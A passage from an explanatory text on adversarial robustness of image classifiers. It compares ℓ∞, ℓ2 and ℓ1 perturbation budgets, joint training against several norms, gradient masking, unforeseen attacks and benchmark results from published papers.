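| Every value by 2/255 | 0.008 | 0.43 | 24.1 |
| One value by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Twelve values by 1 | 1 | 3.46 | 12 |

A network could be robust to perturbations within the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 but not to those within the ℓ2 limit of 0.5, or the reverse, because neither set contains the other. Changing all 3072 values of an image by 8/255 stays within the ℓ∞ limit, but the change has an ℓ2 length of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which is more than three times the ℓ2 limit. Changing one value by 0.5 stays within the ℓ2 limit but is about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit.

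The sets overlap, so robustness to one kind of perturbation guarantees a little robustness to the other. Any perturbation with an ℓ2 length of at most 8/255 lies in the box, because no single value can change by more than the perturbation's length. Robustness in the box therefore guarantees ℓ2 robustness up to 0.031, a sixteenth of the usual budget. In the other direction, ℓ2 robustness at 0.5 guarantees ℓ∞ robustness only up to 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3/255. Robustness may extend further in practice, but only an experiment can show this.

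### One network under three norms

Scionis and colleagues also ran their minimum-norm attacks on networks trained under other norms. The table gives accuracies for four of the CIFAR-10 networks they attacked, again named after lead authors. The Maini network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019).

| Network | Norms used in training | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 12 |
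|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal | ℓ∞ | 66.7% | 62.7% | 7.8% |
| Maini | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 36.0% | 58.9% | 40.3% |
| Rade, ResNet-18 | ℓ∞ | 57.4% | 65.3% | 4.4% |
| Rade, ResNet-18 | ℓ2 | 44.0% | 77.1% | 43.6% |

Gowal's network does almost as well under ℓ2 attacks as under ℓ∞ attacks but fails under ℓ1 attacks. The geometry may explain why. An ℓ2 attack that spreads its budget evenly changes each value by only 2.3/255, well within the ℓ∞ limit used in training. An ℓ1 attack spread evenly would change each value by just 1/255, so it is more effective to concentrate the budget in a few changes larger than any used in training.

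A ranking of networks under one norm can fail under another. Gowal's network leads Maini's by 30.7 points under ℓ∞ but trails it by 32.5 under ℓ1. The two networks also differ in architecture and training data, so their accuracies don't show how much accuracy is lost by training on three norms. The Maini network's 40.3% accuracy under ℓ1 shows that a network can be at least partly robust to perturbations with an ℓ1 budget of 12.

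The two ResNet-18 networks make a closer comparison, because they share an architecture and come from the same paper. The one trained under ℓ2 is 13.4 points worse than the other under ℓ∞, 11.8 points better under ℓ2 and 39.2 points better under ℓ1. Other training details may still differ.

### Why robustness to two norms can conflict

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) constructs artificial data on which no classifier can do well under both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. Every example has a label of +1 or −1 and one strong value that equals the label with a fixed probability. It also has d weak values, each with a mean of η times the label and a standard deviation of 1. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η can shift every weak value so that its mean matches the wrong label. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong value.

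Suppose the ℓ∞ attacker shifts the weak values of an example from class +1, so that its strong value is typical of +1 and its weak values are typical of −1. If the ℓ1 attacker flips the strong value of an example from class −1, the result looks exactly the same. The true labels differ, so a classifier that is right about one is wrong about the other. The same holds with the classes swapped. Accuracies under these two perturbations therefore add up to 100%, so the average of the two robust accuracies can't exceed 50%.

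For example, with d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sum of the weak values averages 300 in the direction of the correct label, with a standard deviation of 100, so a classifier that uses this sum is right 99.9% of the time. The ℓ1 attacker can lower the sum by only 2, which barely changes the accuracy. The ℓ∞ attacker can lower it by 600, which reduces accuracy to about 0.1%. If the strong value matches the label 95% of the time, a classifier that uses only that value has 95% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack and zero under the ℓ1 attack.

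Real photographs don't divide neatly into strong and weak values, and the proof doesn't show how large the conflict is for them. Tramèr and Boneh measured that separately.

### Training against several kinds of perturbation

Tramèr and Boneh trained one network against several kinds of perturbation by running an attack of each kind on every training image. Their "max" strategy trains on the perturbed version of each image with the highest loss, and their "avg" strategy trains on all the perturbed versions. They used wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, with budgets of 4/255 for ℓ∞ and 2000/255 (about 7.8) for ℓ1, and tested them on 1,000 images. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under the attacks in both norms.

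| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both, "avg" | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Both, "max" | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

If robustness to one norm did not reduce robustness to the other, a single network could reach 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞, 66.2% under ℓ1 and up to 66.2% under both. The "max" network falls about four to five points short of each figure. The conflict between the norms is much milder than in the artificial data, and the network's accuracy under both norms is still 45 points higher than that of the network trained only under ℓ∞. Both jointly trained networks had 100% accuracy on their training images, so the shortfall appears only on new images.

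Tramèr and Boneh list 20 restarts for the gradient attacks on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* objects that they mention no restarts and that using them might have lowered these accuracies, but the objection carries little weight here because restarts are listed.

On MNIST, gradient masking made a network trained under ℓ∞ perturbations appear robust to ℓ2 perturbations. The network, trained with a budget of 0.3, had 78.1% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD with a budget of 2, but only 14.0% under the Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients. A network trained under ℓ2 had 74.7% accuracy under the same PGD attack, so an experimenter who used only PGD would prefer the ℓ∞-trained network even for ℓ2 perturbations. Under all the ℓ2 attacks combined, the ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy was 11.3%, compared with 71.8% for the ℓ2-trained network.

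Tramèr and Boneh trace this to the thresholding filters that the ℓ∞-trained network learns. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 is too small to push a black pixel past the threshold. An ℓ2 budget of 2 can turn four black pixels white, but the filters give PGD no gradient for choosing them. The "max" network trained on all three norms also learned thresholds. Its accuracy was 75.7% under ℓ2 PGD, 56.0% under all ℓ2 attacks and 52.4% under the attacks of all three norms. Testing under a new norm therefore requires the same checks for a weak attack as testing under the training norm.

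An attacker can also mix kinds of perturbation, for instance by using half the allowed rotation and half the allowed ℓ∞ perturbation. One CIFAR-10 network, trained against both ℓ∞ perturbations and small rotations and shifts, was 65.7% accurate when the attacker had to choose one kind for each image. Mixing them lowered accuracy to 56.0%. On MNIST, the same change lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%.

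Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations helped the attacker less. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 61.1% to 58.0%. Mixing them wouldn't help at all against a linear classifier. An attacker who uses a share β of one budget and 1 − β of the other lowers the margin by the same weighted average of the largest drops each type could cause alone, which never exceeds the larger of the two. This argument doesn't cover rotations, because they move pixel values around instead of adding to them.

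### Attacks the designer did not foresee

Joint training requires a list of expected perturbations. Many changes that leave an image's content intact are hard to list, and norms describe them badly. Moving a pattern of black and white stripes sideways by the width of one stripe can change every pixel value by 1, though the picture still shows stripes. *NAPPure* (2025) notes that such non-additive perturbations expose different vulnerabilities from additive ones.

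In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) define an unforeseen attack as one that a defence's designer did not know about and that leaves the true label unchanged. They trained 48 networks, mostly on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, against eight attacks. Three of the attacks limit pixel changes using the three norms, and the other five warp the image, perturb its JPEG-compressed form, or cover it with fog, snow or striped noise. An optimiser searches for the most harmful fog or snow, much as PGD searches for the most harmful pixel changes.

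Because the attacks differ in difficulty, Kang and colleagues normalize the accuracies for each attack. They add up a network's accuracies at six attack strengths and divide by the sum of the best accuracies that adversarial training against that attack achieved, giving the score as a percentage. These best accuracies are adversarial test accuracies under the attack used in training. A network whose accuracies add up to 240, where the best ones add up to 400, scores 60. The unforeseen score below is the average over the six attacks other than ℓ∞ and ℓ2, and the training budgets are on the scale from 0 to 255.

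| Training attack and budget | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | Unforeseen score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, 2400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| ℓ∞, 8, and ℓ2, 2400 | 76.5% | 80.0 | 50.8 |

Some robustness carries over, since every adversarially trained network in the table has at least twice the unforeseen score of the ordinary one. But raising the ℓ∞ training budget from 4 to 16 raises the ℓ∞ score by 17 points and lowers the unforeseen score by nearly 5, so an experimenter who tested only under ℓ∞ would see the improvement and miss the loss. Training under ℓ2 gives a better unforeseen score than any of the ℓ∞ budgets, and adding ℓ∞ training to it doubles the computation for almost no gain.

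A method can also improve robustness to other perturbations more than an ℓ∞ test shows. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple image alterations and uses no attack, raised a ResNet-50's unforeseen score from 13.2 to 23.2, but its ℓ∞ score only from 2.7 to 6.1.

A later benchmark, *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023), tested 16 defended networks against nine attack types at 20 strengths each. Average robustness across these attacks had improved, but every network did worse than random guessing against the worst of them. The worst case is a harsher standard than the average, and a less stable one because it depends on which attacks and strengths the benchmark includes. Neither measure covers every attack that a network might face.

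### When the norm changes the result of an experiment

The choice of norm also affects comparisons between experimental conditions. In *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2022), Liu, Tang and colleagues trained 20 architectures on CIFAR-10 with the same settings, using PGD under ℓ∞ at 8/255, and then tested each with PGD under three norms. The table compares ResNet, a convolutional network, with PVTv2, a transformer, which uses a mechanism called attention to relate distant parts of the image.

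| Architecture | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 1.5 | ℓ1, 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 87.9% | 54.2% | 17.5% | 15.9% |
| PVTv2 | 76.0% | 46.5% | 35.8% | 46.1% |

ResNet's accuracy is nearly 8 points higher than the other network's under the training norm, but 30 points lower under ℓ1. Liu and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks tend to overfit to the attack used in training. But the attack could account for part of the ℓ1 difference. Tramèr and Boneh found the standard ℓ1 version of PGD inefficient because each step changes only one input value, and a weak attack may overestimate the two networks' robustness by different amounts.

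More recent results favour convolutional networks. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) further trains 40 pretrained networks on six datasets, with two loss functions and three ways of updating the weights, for a total of 1,440 combinations. The training attack is always ten-step APGD under ℓ∞ at 4/255. Each combination is tested in five ways: on clean images, on common corruptions such as blur and snow, and against AutoAttack under ℓ∞ at 4/255, under ℓ2 at 2 and under ℓ1 at 75.

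Across these 7,200 measurements, convolutional networks pretrained on large labelled datasets often did best. TRADES did better overall than plain adversarial training, especially on large networks. The conflict with Liu and colleagues' results may come from the pretraining, since their networks started from random weights. It may also come from the tests, because doing well on clean images and common corruptions takes different qualities from resisting an ℓ1 attack. A claim that one architecture generalises better to new perturbations therefore needs to specify both the training and the perturbations.

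### When a single norm is the right test

Some researchers say that an ℓ∞-trained network has overfitted if it fails under ℓ1 or ℓ2. Tramèr and Boneh consider this somewhat unfair to Mądry and colleagues, whose MNIST network does what they trained it to do. The stated threat model also makes their claim testable. If someone claims a robust accuracy of at least 50% at ℓ∞ 8/255, a critic can refute it by finding perturbations within that bound that cause errors on more than half the images. A claim that a network is "robust" can't be refuted this way unless it specifies a set of perturbations.

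Testing with a single norm is right when the conclusion is about that norm. Schmidt and colleagues, for instance, needed only ℓ∞ perturbations to show that robust learning can take more data than ordinary learning. A single norm is also right for comparing two methods for solving the ℓ∞ training problem, or for an application where the attacker can make only small changes to each value. Dai and colleagues call this the full-knowledge setting, because the designer knows in advance every attack that the test will include.

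In most applications the designer knows only some of the possible attacks. Kang and colleagues point out that real attackers need not keep to small ℓp perturbations and can change their methods over time, so testing only with the training attack overestimates robustness. A claim of robustness in such an application needs tests with attacks that were not used in the design.

Dai and colleagues count an attack as known to the designer if information about it influences the choice of model, even if no training image contains it. A designer could sensibly use the scores above on the six unforeseen attacks to choose an ℓ∞ training budget of 4 rather than 16, but those attacks would no longer be unforeseen for the chosen network.
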